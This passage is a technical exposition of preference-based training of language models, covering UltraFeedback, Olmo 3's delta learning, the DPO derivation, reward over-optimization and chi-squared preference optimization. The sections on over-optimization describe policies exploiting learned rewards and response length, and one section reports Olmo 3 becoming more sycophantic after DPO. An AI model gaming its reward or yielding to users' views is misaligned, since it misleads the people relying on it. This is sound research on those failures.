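Cui and colleagues started with 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, including real conversations with ChatGPT and questions that invite common misconceptions. For each prompt they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to weak open models such as Alpaca-7B. They also gave each model a randomly chosen instruction, for example to admit uncertainty, to make the answers more varied. The pool included models of several sizes from the same family. If every good answer had come from one family, a reward model could have learned to recognize that family's style instead of answer quality.

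GPT-4 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on four aspects: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It received all four answers to a prompt together, with a description of each score, and wrote a reason for every score it gave. For instruction-following, 1 meant an irrelevant answer and 5 meant one that met every requirement. Cui and colleagues averaged the four scores and marked the answer with the higher average in each pair as preferred. Four answers make six pairs, which would give about 384,000 pairs across all prompts, but the dataset has 340,025, presumably because many pairs were ties.

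In one example, a user asked when to take vitamin D supplements. GPT-4 rated four answers for instruction-following, giving Falcon-40B's a 3, its own a 4, and those of Llama 2 70B and UltraLM-13B a 5 each. It marked its own answer down for lack of detail. These scores alone would produce five preference pairs and one tie, and the longer answer would be preferred in all five pairs.

To check GPT-4's judgements, Cui and colleagues asked three students to label 400 pairs, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback, as a win, a tie or a loss. GPT-4 agreed with each student about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. The students agreed with one another 55% to 58% of the time, so by this measure GPT-4 is about as good as one more annotator. But an agreement rate does not show whether the disagreements are random or come from a consistent bias.

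The same question applies to grading the finished model. Cui and colleagues fitted a reward model to UltraFeedback and other datasets, trained a chatbot against it, and had GPT-4 compare the chatbot's answers with those of other models. GPT-4 was therefore both a labeller and the grader. On 266 comparisons that people also judged, the chatbot's average win rate was 67.3% according to GPT-4 and 64.3% according to people. The averages are close because larger differences on individual sets of prompts cancel out. On one set, GPT-4 gave the chatbot a win rate of 61.0% and people gave it 46.3%, while on another the figures were 57.1% and 68.1%.

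A model trained on labels that agree well with people's judgments may not improve in other ways. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports scores for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, before and after preference training on several datasets. Training on UltraFeedback lowered its scores on eight of nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, while training on the preference data used for Tülu 3, an open model, raised all nine.

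### Olmo 3 and labels without a judge

*Olmo 3* (2025) documents how the Allen Institute for AI trained a family of fully open language models. The preference stage for the chat models used about 260,000 pairs. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a GPT model judged half of the single-turn pairs, and the other half had no judge.

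In the pairs labelled without a judge, the preferred answer always came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected answer from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. This is called delta learning because it relies on the difference in quality between the two answers. A fixed rule assigns the labels without using the text, so a label is wrong if the small model answers correctly and the large one does not.

A model can still learn things from preferences labelled by the rule that it can't learn from imitation. Further training on Qwen3 32B's outputs worsened the performance of the Olmo models that reason at length before answering, but pairing the same outputs with the small model's made them useful training data.

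The Olmo team built the judged pairs with the UltraFeedback recipe, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. At first these pairs worked no better than the data for the previous Olmo model. The team suspected that the newer models writing the answers were all so good that the preferred and rejected answers hardly differed. They then included answers from weak models in every set and used the worst answer in each set as the rejected one. The table gives the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model on nine benchmarks.

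| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.9 |
| Pairs from the previous Olmo model | 55.5 |
| GPT-4.1 judging stronger answers | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, no judge | 57.6 |
| Both kinds of pair | 60.4 |

The average does not show that the score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 83.2 to 78.6 with the unjudged pairs alone. With both kinds of pair, it was 83.0. The method may also depend on the choice of models, since *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports consistently low performance when one dataset's answers came from other pairs of models.

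Both kinds of pair favoured long answers, because GPT judges tend to prefer them and large models tend to write them. In a fifth of the pairs, the preferred answer was more than about 550 tokens longer. The Olmo team therefore kept only chat pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. The resulting model scored lower on mathematics tests, where longer answers help, but the team almost always preferred its answers. The team accepted the lower scores at this stage, and the model did better after later reinforcement learning.

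That filter corrected a known bias, but others may remain in the data. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on the same reasoning pairs as Olmo 3, so any consistent error in those pairs could affect both families of models.

### From a KL penalty to a loss on pairs

Olmo 3 learned from its pairs through direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains the policy without a separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the objective that reward-model training usually maximizes. For a prompt $x$, the policy $\pi$ should earn a high reward $r$ without moving far from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model that training started from:

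$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The second expectation is the KL divergence from the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets its price. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

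The normalizer $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving the definition for $r$ and substituting it into the objective turns the objective into

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

This formula is hard to use directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. DPO avoids the sum by reading the formula backwards, as an expression for the reward:

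$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

A response's reward is thus given by how much more probable it is under the best policy than under the reference, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the constant cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi$, gives the difference in log-ratios between the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$:

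$$\rho=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta\rho).$$

This is the ordinary reward-model loss with $\beta\rho$ as the difference in reward. Training needs only the probabilities that two language models give to responses already in the dataset.

DPO is offline reinforcement learning with a single step per episode. It trains on a fixed dataset and generates no new responses. The whole response counts as one action, so there is no later state to value, and the loss contains no target like the one in Q-learning.

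The reference policy may not be the policy that produced the data. UltraFeedback's answers came from 17 models, and most of Olmo 3's pairs came from models outside the Olmo family. Conservative methods for robots aim to keep the policy close to the data, but keeping a language model close to its reference does not ensure this. Some developers bring the reference model closer to the data by first training it to imitate the preferred responses.

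### What beta controls

The coefficient $\beta$ determines how far the policy must move to fit a given preference. Suppose training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, so that $\rho=\log4\approx1.39$. The loss on every pair starts at 0.69. This change lowers it to 0.22 with $\beta=1$, but only to 0.63 with $\beta=0.1$, which leaves a strong incentive to move further.

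To reduce the loss to 0.13, $\beta\rho$ has to reach 2. With $\beta=1$, the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one must grow by a factor of about 7. With $\beta=0.1$, they must grow by a factor of about 500 million. Because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, raising the probability of each token in a 200-token chosen response by a factor of about 1.1 produces the larger increase.

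A large $\beta$ therefore keeps the policy close to the reference on the logged responses. However, the KL divergence appears only in the derivation, and the loss does not measure how much probability the policy gives to responses outside the dataset.

### The labeller's preferences without a reward model

DPO removes the reward model as a separate network, but the log-ratio takes over its job. In the example with responses A, B and C, the labeller wrongly marked B the winner over A in about 60% of comparisons. If the reference policy gives A and B 50% each and never answers C, the DPO loss is lowest when

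$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(A)}=\log\frac{0.6}{0.4}\approx0.4.$$

For any $\beta$, a reward model and a KL penalty would produce exactly this policy from the same labels, so DPO also does worse here than copying the data.

*How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) found some evidence that a trained model picks up its judge's preferences. Tülu 3's preference data came from answers that GPT-4o had rated. The study picked cases where GPT-4o and Tülu's base model recommended different brands, and asked the model at each stage of training to choose between the two. DPO moved its choices towards GPT-4o's brand by 8 points, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14. The study used a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that had rated the data, so its recommendations only approximate the original judge's preferences.

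This can happen without a judge. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data* found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model gave in to the user's view more than twice as often after DPO. Training on the unjudged pairs alone raised this rate more than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone.

### Over-optimization when the labels are correct

Optimization can go wrong even without biased labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) removed label bias by treating the scores of a large "gold" reward model as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the higher-scoring response as better, so every label was correct by definition. They fitted smaller reward models to 90,000 of these pairs and trained policies against those models. This was fixed-label training, since the policies kept generating new responses while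 the labelled pairs stayed the same.

As training went on, the smaller reward models' scores kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each reward model. The score peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting value when $d$ is $e$ times as large, or about 2.7 times. They got a different curve, $R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)$, for best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from an unchanged policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

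They also considered whether random noise in the learned scores could explain the fall in true quality. If each score were the true reward plus independent noise, either normally distributed or small, then picking high scores would partly mean picking outputs whose noise happened to be high. True quality would rise more slowly than the scores, but it would still rise. The fall shows that the reward models' errors were not independent noise, or that the noise was neither normally distributed nor small. More comparisons and larger reward models both reduced the problem, as expected when the labels are right.

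Mild optimization can look entirely safe. In *UltraFeedback*, best-of-$n$ sampling raised a chatbot's win rate from 76.5% with one response to 91.5% with 16, and there was no sign of a decline. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is only 1.8 nats for 16 responses. Gao and colleagues sampled up to 60,000 responses, or 10 nats.

A KL penalty did not raise the best gold score the policies could reach at a given distance. It only made training settle at a smaller distance, much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty is useful only to someone who already knows roughly at what distance the gold score peaks.

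### The same decline without a reward model

DPO has no reward model to exploit and never generates responses during training, so one might expect it to avoid this decline. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested this with DPO and two related losses. All three use $\beta\rho$ and differ in how much they reward a larger margin:

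| Loss | Formula | Where the loss stops falling |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta\rho)$ | Never |
| IPO | $(\beta\rho-1)^2$ | At $\beta\rho=1$, then it rises |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-\beta\rho)$ | At $\beta\rho=1$, then it stays at zero |

They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$ for each loss and size. People had labelled the dataset's roughly 92,000 pairs of summaries, so the results are evidence about the training method but reveal little about AI labellers. A version of GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset, and they used its verdicts as the measure of true quality.

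For all three losses, the win rate rose as the policy moved away from the reference, then fell once the policy had moved too far. The 1-billion-parameter models moved furthest, and their win rates declined almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter models declined less, and with IPO they showed little or no decline. At a given $\beta$, policies trained with IPO generally stayed closer to the reference than those trained with the other losses, which is consistent with IPO's penalty on margins that are too large.

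Rafailov and colleagues fitted Gao's formula to these curves, using win rate in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the fit is evidence of a similar hump but not of a particular mechanism.

With a small $\beta$, most models reached their best win rate after seeing about a quarter of the data. The win rate then fell while the KL divergence kept growing. Because the decline began during the first pass through the data, it doesn't fit well with the usual picture of overfitting, in which a model memorizes examples over many passes.

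Within each model size, a policy's win rate had no clear relation to its loss or to how often its implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, ranked held-out pairs correctly. Someone with only the preference data therefore could not have used these measures to find the best point to stop training.

The Olmo team used outside tests to solve the same problem. As they added delta-learning pairs, their model's scores on a chat benchmark and a logic benchmark rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then stopped improving or fell, while its score on competition mathematics was still rising. They tuned the size of the dataset on their benchmarks. This works only if the benchmarks are a better measure of what people want than the labels are.

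### Length, and the limits of staying close

Response length is an easy pattern for a policy to learn from preference data. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well the length of a model's own summaries predicted its implicit reward. Length was a much better predictor for the 1-billion-parameter models than for the larger ones, and a better predictor when the policy had stayed closer to the reference model.

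That second result suggests a drawback of conservative training. A policy that is allowed to change only a little seems to change mainly in simple features, and length is one of the simplest. A large $\beta$ would then reduce the total change but increase the share that depends on length.

A length penalty did not stop the 2.8-billion-parameter model from getting worse after a point either, and it may have made the decline sharper. The penalty changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, and it lowered the win rate when the policy was close to the reference. Length was evidently one of several features that the policies exploited.

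### Why unseen responses are free to grow

The loss depends only on the probabilities of responses in the dataset, and only on their ratios. Suppose the reference policy in the three-response example gives C a probability of 1% and splits the rest equally between A and B. With $\beta=1$, the DPO loss is lowest for any policy that makes B one and a half times as probable as A:

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL from reference | True reward |
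|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, C unchanged | 39.6% | 59.4% | 1% | 0.673 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| DPO, C takes over | 4% | 6% | 90% | 0.673 | 3.8 | 0.05 |
| Reward model and KL penalty | 39% | 58% | 3% | not used | 0.03 | 0.50 |

The first two policies have exactly the same loss, although one of them almost always gives the worst response. In the last row, the reward model still overrates C, with a score of 2.0. But the explicit KL penalty applies to every response the policy might give, so the policy gives C only about 3% of the time.

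Rafailov and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the dataset contains conflicting preferences of a suitable kind and is missing at least one possible response to every prompt, then infinitely many policies minimize the loss while giving some probability to responses outside the dataset. Real datasets contain only a tiny share of the possible responses, so the second condition nearly always holds.

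Whether C's probability grows depends on how the network generalizes. If the policy had a separate adjustable score for each response, the loss would not change C's score. In a language model, all responses share the same parameters, so an update that lowers the probability of the rejected response can also lower that of the chosen one and raise that of another response.

Rafailov and colleagues observed this in a small recurrent network trained on a toy problem with a tree of possible action sequences. The network first imitated three sequences, then learned from a single preference between two of them. With all three losses, a substantial share of the probability moved to sequences outside the data, and the two compared sequences became less likely. The DPO results varied a lot between repeated runs, as one would expect if the loss doesn't determine where the probability goes.

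In the summarization models, too, the preferred summaries became less probable during training. Some of this drop was harmless, because the win rate rose at first. A policy has to move probability away from the logged responses to produce better ones, but the loss does not distinguish better unseen responses from worse ones.

Rafailov and colleagues also suggest that DPO may suffer from the error that affects Q-learning, even though its loss has only one step. If each token is an action, one can read the outputs of a DPO-trained model as values $Q$ divided by $\beta$. The value of a partial response then includes the term

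$$\beta\log\sum_a e^{Q(a)/\beta},$$

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. This is the smooth maximum that conservative Q-learning pushes down. As $\beta$ shrinks, it approaches the plain maximum, which picks out overrated tokens. Errors could then spread from token to token, and a small $\beta$ would make them worse. The experiments are consistent with this reading but do not isolate the effect.

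### Weighting the pairs by the current policy

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, try to correct the weak penalty without generating new responses. They start from an approximation of the DPO loss that holds near the beginning of training, when $\rho$ is small:

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\rho)\approx\log2-\tfrac12\beta\rho+\tfrac18\beta^2\rho^2.$$

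The middle term favours the chosen response. The last term penalises large changes and is the only part that acts like a KL penalty. If the responses came from the current policy, the last term's gradient would point in the same direction as that of the true KL divergence. With a fixed dataset, the two gradients stop matching once the policy has moved. In a problem with four possible actions, Nguyen and colleagues found that they could point in opposing directions at small $\beta$.

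Their remedy is importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another. It multiplies the loss on each pair by

$$w=\min\left(\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},\;\epsilon\right).$$

Pairs that the current policy is likely to produce get more weight, and pairs it has become unlikely to produce get less. The cap $\epsilon$ prevents a few pairs with very large weights from dominating.

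In the three-response example, the weight of a pair containing A and B is 0.96 while C's probability is 1%. If C gains most of the probability, the weight falls to about 0.01. The method thus almost stops training on a prompt once the policy has drifted away from the logged responses, which resembles early stopping for each pair separately. It does not bring C's probability back down. Nguyen and colleagues observed the average ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ fall during training, as expected from this account.

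They tested the method on Reddit summaries with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model. As in Gao's experiment, a gold reward model supplied the labels and graded the results, so the labels were correct by definition. With a weak penalty, $\beta=0.01$, DPO and most of its variants peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. The weighted version kept improving or levelled off over two passes through the data, with a much smaller KL divergence. With $\beta=0.1$, the weighted version moved further from the reference than the other methods and had a higher win rate.

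The cap still needs tuning. The best setting Nguyen and colleagues tried was $\log\epsilon=1$, which gave a win rate of about 92%. A larger cap follows the current policy more closely, but it lets a small number of pairs dominate training.

They also trained models on two ordinary preference datasets, Anthropic's human-labelled conversations and UltraFeedback. For the models trained on Anthropic's dataset, the table gives win rates against the preferred responses, according to a reward model and an AI judge. The models trained on UltraFeedback were tested on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two chat benchmarks that AI judges grade.

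| Method | Anthropic data, reward model | Anthropic data, AI judge | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8 | 71.1 | 5.81 | 5.39 |
| DPO with an imitation loss | 81.5 | 66.5 | 5.77 | 5.29 |
| DPO with a length penalty | 83.9 | 58.0 | 3.71 | 5.24 |
| χPO, with a stronger penalty than KL | 81.3 | 67.2 | 6.85 | 5.09 |
| DPO with importance weights | 84.6 | 74.0 | 6.33 | 5.44 |

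On the Anthropic data, importance weights improved on plain DPO by about 3 points under both the reward model and the AI judge. The length penalty ranked second under the reward model but last under the AI judge.

The gains on UltraFeedback were smaller: half a point on AlpacaEval and 0.05 on MT-Bench's ten-point scale. One possible reason is that the correction assumes the responses came from the reference policy, whereas UltraFeedback's came from 17 other models. The experiment also tested only $\beta=0.05$ and made a single pass through the data, so there may have been less decline to prevent.

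At any moment, every comparison between A and B gets the same weight, whichever response won. If B wins 60% of them, the policy that best fits them still makes B 1.5 times as probable as A at $\beta=1$.

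## Chi-squared preference optimization and what its guarantee covers

A policy trained with DPO can get worse even when every label is correct. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) consider two explanations in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. A fixed dataset may hold too little information about the responses it rarely contains, in which case no algorithm could prevent the decline, or the algorithm may make poor use of adequate data. They find that the algorithm causes much of the problem. They propose a replacement for DPO's loss, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), and prove a guarantee for it.

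### How well the data cover a policy

The guarantee depends on the coverage coefficient of a policy $\pi$:

$$C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, which is assumed to have generated the responses in the data. The coefficient averages these ratios over the policy's own responses, whereas Song and colleagues' coverage measure takes the largest ratio. A policy that matches the reference has a coefficient of 1, and higher values mean worse coverage. If the reference gives A and B a probability of 49.5% each and C a probability of 1%, always answering B has a coefficient of about 2 and always answering C has a coefficient of 100. Subtracting 1 from the coefficient gives the chi-squared divergence, which conservative Q-learning also penalizes.

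The coefficient $C^\pi$ limits how much a reward model's errors can grow when the policy moves away from the reference. If the model's typical error is $\varepsilon$ on responses from the reference, its average error on responses from $\pi$ is at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$. For the policy that always answers C, the error could be ten times as large as on the data.

An algorithm has a single-policy guarantee if the number of comparisons it needs to compete with any policy $\pi^*$ depends only on the coverage of $\pi^*$. With an all-policy guarantee, the number depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. Suppose the reference gives some useless response a probability of one in a million. The policy that always gives this response has a coefficient of a million, which raises the data requirement of an all-policy guarantee even if a good policy has a coefficient of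 2. Huang and colleagues note that an algorithm with no conservatism can achieve an all-policy guarantee. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that data covering every possible response are extremely hard to obtain, because the number of responses grows exponentially with their length.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) had already proved a single-policy guarantee for a pessimistic estimator in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They also proved that a policy can fail if it simply maximizes the best-fitting reward. Their method instead scores each policy by the least favourable reward function among those that fit the comparisons reasonably well. Suppose a well-tested response has an estimated reward of 0.5, give or take 0.05, and a rarely compared response has an estimated reward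 of 0.9, give or take 1. Their lowest plausible rewards are 0.45 and −0.1, so the well-tested response scores higher. The proof requires a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, which makes it hard to apply to a large language model.

### Why a KL penalty is too weak

The KL penalty in DPO's derivation is too weak to provide the missing pessimism. The best policy under this penalty weights responses by $e^{r/\beta}$, so if rewards range from 0 to $R$, a response's probability can grow by a factor of up to about $e^{R/\beta}$. Huang and colleagues prove that χPO's penalty lowers this limit to $1+R/\beta$, up to constants. For $R/\beta=10$, these factors are about 22,000 and 11. A response that the reference policy gives once in 10,000 times could therefore make up most of the KL-penalized policy's output, but χPO would limit it to about one in a thousand.

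KL divergence is also a poor measure of how unreliable the learned reward has become, because it grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, while the possible error grows much faster. Suppose a policy moves 10% of its probability to a response with a reference probability of one in a million. The KL divergence is only about 1.06 nats, but the coverage coefficient is about 10,000, so the reward error could be 100 times as large as on the data.

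### Changing one function in the loss

To get a stronger penalty, Huang and colleagues add a chi-squared term to the KL term. With $z=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the new objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[f(z)\big],\qquad f(z)=\tfrac12(z-1)^2+z\log z.$$

The squared part of $f$ gives half the chi-squared divergence, and $z\log z$ gives the KL divergence. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective. The quantity $r(x,y)-\beta f'(z)$ must therefore be the same for every response to a given prompt. The derivative $f'(z)$ is $z+\log z$, so

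$$r(x,y)=\beta\,(z+\log z)+\text{a constant that depends only on }x.$$

The corresponding formula for DPO has $\log z$ in place of $z+\log z$. The constant again cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula compares two responses, which gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\text{PO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}_{2R}\big[\beta\phi(z_w)-\beta\phi(z_l)\big]\Big),\qquad \phi(z)=z+\log z,$$

where $z_w$ and $z_l$ are the ratios for the chosen and rejected responses. The clip keeps the difference between $-2R$ and $2R$, because the ratios can become very large.

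The link function $\phi$ determines how far the policy must move from the reference policy to fit a given reward margin. Suppose the margin is 2, $\beta=0.1$, and the rejected response keeps its reference probability. χPO then has to make the chosen response 18 times as probable as it is under the reference policy, while DPO has to make it about 500 million times as probable.

The KL term is kept because, with the chi-squared term alone, the best policy can give poor responses a probability of exactly zero. Many different low rewards would then lead to the same policy, so training could not recover the reward from the policy's probabilities. The KL term keeps every probability positive because $\log z$ falls without limit as $z$ approaches zero. The KL term's weight can be arbitrarily small with little effect on the guarantee. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026)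 uses the same combination of penalties to get a single-policy guarantee for a variant of DPO that also learns from ratings.

Huang and colleagues also analyse a version that trains a separate reward model, then trains a policy against it under a chi-squared penalty. This version has a similar guarantee and needs no KL term.

### An example with two rare responses

Huang and colleagues compare the two methods on a problem with four possible responses. With 100 comparisons, it looks like this:

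| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Rival reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare 1 | 0.5% | 1 | 0 |
| Rare 2 | 0.5% | 0 | 1 |
| Filler | 49% | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm has to choose between the two reward functions, only one of which is correct. There is a 13% chance that neither rare response appears among the 200 responses in the data. Both functions then fit the data equally well, and the algorithm may choose the wrong one.

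No algorithm could learn from such data that Rare 1 is the best response, so part of the shortfall is unavoidable. But Safe has a coverage coefficient of only 2, and both reward functions agree on its value. A good algorithm should do about as well as always answering Safe, which earns 0.5. The table shows the policies that result from the rival reward:

| $\beta$ | DPO answers Rare 2 | DPO's true reward | χPO answers Rare 2 | χPO's true reward |
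|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 0.00 | 5.1% | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 59.6% | 0.20 | 2.9% | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 10.1% | 0.42 | 1.7% | 0.39 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.31 | 0.7% | 0.28 |

At $\beta=0.1$, DPO does worse than the reference policy, which earns about 0.26. It also lowers the probability of both responses that appear in the data, Safe from 50% to 40% and Filler almost to zero. Rafailov and colleagues saw a similar effect in their summarization models. With the same $\beta$, χPO raises Safe to 93%.

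DPO recovers at $\beta=0.2$, so this problem alone does not rule out a good choice of $\beta$. Huang and colleagues therefore add a second prompt, for which Safe is only slightly better than the other responses. With 100 comparisons, its advantage is about 0.075. DPO needs a small $\beta$ to learn such a slight preference, but a small $\beta$ makes it choose Rare 2 on the original prompt. For $n$ comparisons, the threshold is $\beta=1/(2\log n)$, or about 0.11 here. Above it, DPO chooses Safe at most two-thirds of the time on the added prompt. Below it, DPO's average loss on the two prompts is at least 1/16, however large $n$ is.

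Even with the best $\beta$, DPO's shortfall in this problem shrinks no faster than $1/\log n$, while χPO's shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many comparisons at the $1/\sqrt n$ rate, but at the $1/\log n$ rate it requires squaring their number, for example from a thousand to a million.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a policy and $\hat\pi$ the policy that χPO learns from $n$ comparisons. Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

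$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;Ve^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\beta\,C^{\pi^*}+\frac{V^2e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta n}.$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out constant factors, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could represent, though the result extends to infinite classes. $V$ bounds the reward differences that these policies can imply. The first term is the error from limited data. The term $\beta C^{\pi^*}$ is the error from too much caution, and the last term is the error from over-optimization, which grows as $\beta$ shrinks. With the best $\beta$ for a given $\pi^*$, the whole bound is within a constant factor of the first term.

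The bound does not depend on how well the data cover bad policies. Since the reference policy has a coefficient of 1, the theorem also implies that, with enough data and a suitable $\beta$, χPO can't end up much worse than the model it started from.

The proof works because the penalty grows faster than the possible error. If $\varepsilon$ is the reward error on the data, the learned policy's reward could be overestimated by about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, where $C$ is its own coverage coefficient. The penalty subtracts about $\beta C/2$. Whatever the value of $C$,

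$$\varepsilon\sqrt C-\tfrac12\beta C\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta},$$

so moving further from the data can't produce an unlimited error. A KL penalty gives no such bound, because $\sqrt C$ can be enormous while the KL divergence is small.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

| Assumption | Possible problem in practice |
|---|---|
| Both responses in each pair come from the reference policy | Many datasets contain other models' responses |
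| Labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the true reward, which lies between 0 and $R$ | The labeller may be biased or have circular preferences |
| The model can represent the best policy under the combined penalty | The model may be too small |
| Implied reward differences never exceed $V$ | Checking every pair of responses is impractical |
| Training finds the policy with the lowest loss | Neural network training finds only an approximate solution |

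The best $\beta$ depends on $C^{\pi^*}$, which is usually unknown, and Huang and colleagues do not know how to choose $\beta$ from the data. A $\beta$ set without using $C^{\pi^*}$ still gives a guarantee for all policies at once, but the bound grows with $C^{\pi^*}$ rather than with its square root.

The dependence on the reward range is much more severe, because the number of comparisons needed grows as $e^{4R}$. Raising $R$ from 1 to 5 multiplies it by about nine million, even before counting any increase in $V$. This happens because large reward gaps are hard to tell apart under the Bradley–Terry formula. A response that is worse by 5 wins 0.67% of comparisons, and one that is worse by 6 wins 0.25%. In 500 comparisons, the first would win about three times on average and the second about once. Huang and colleagues report that all earlier work has this kind of exponential dependence.

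The constants also make the bound too loose to certify a real model. Even with $R=V=1$, the bound exceeds the reward range unless $n$ is at least about $250{,}000\,C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)$. With $C^{\pi^*}=2$ and a logarithm of only 10, that is five million comparisons, while UltraFeedback has about 340,000. The theorem is more useful for understanding how errors scale with coverage than for predicting how well a particular chatbot will perform.

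A single-policy guarantee is impossible if preferences do not have to follow a single scale. The goal is then a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues construct two problems in which the data cover such a policy well, and prove that every algorithm falls short by a fixed amount on at least one of them, however much data it has. An iterative version of χPO can still work, but it needs broader coverage.

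### Summarization results

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on the same Reddit summarization data as Rafailov and colleagues. They trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and used GPT-4o to compare the model's summaries of 512 posts with those in the dataset. The table gives average win rates over three runs, with standard errors.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
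| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

With the standard setup of $\beta=0.05$ and one pass, DPO and χPO did equally well. χPO did better when training was longer or the penalty weaker. At $\beta=0.005$, DPO's summaries almost never won after four passes, while χPO's still won about half the time. This robustness is useful when the best stopping point is unknown, but χPO also declined over four passes at $\beta=0.05$.

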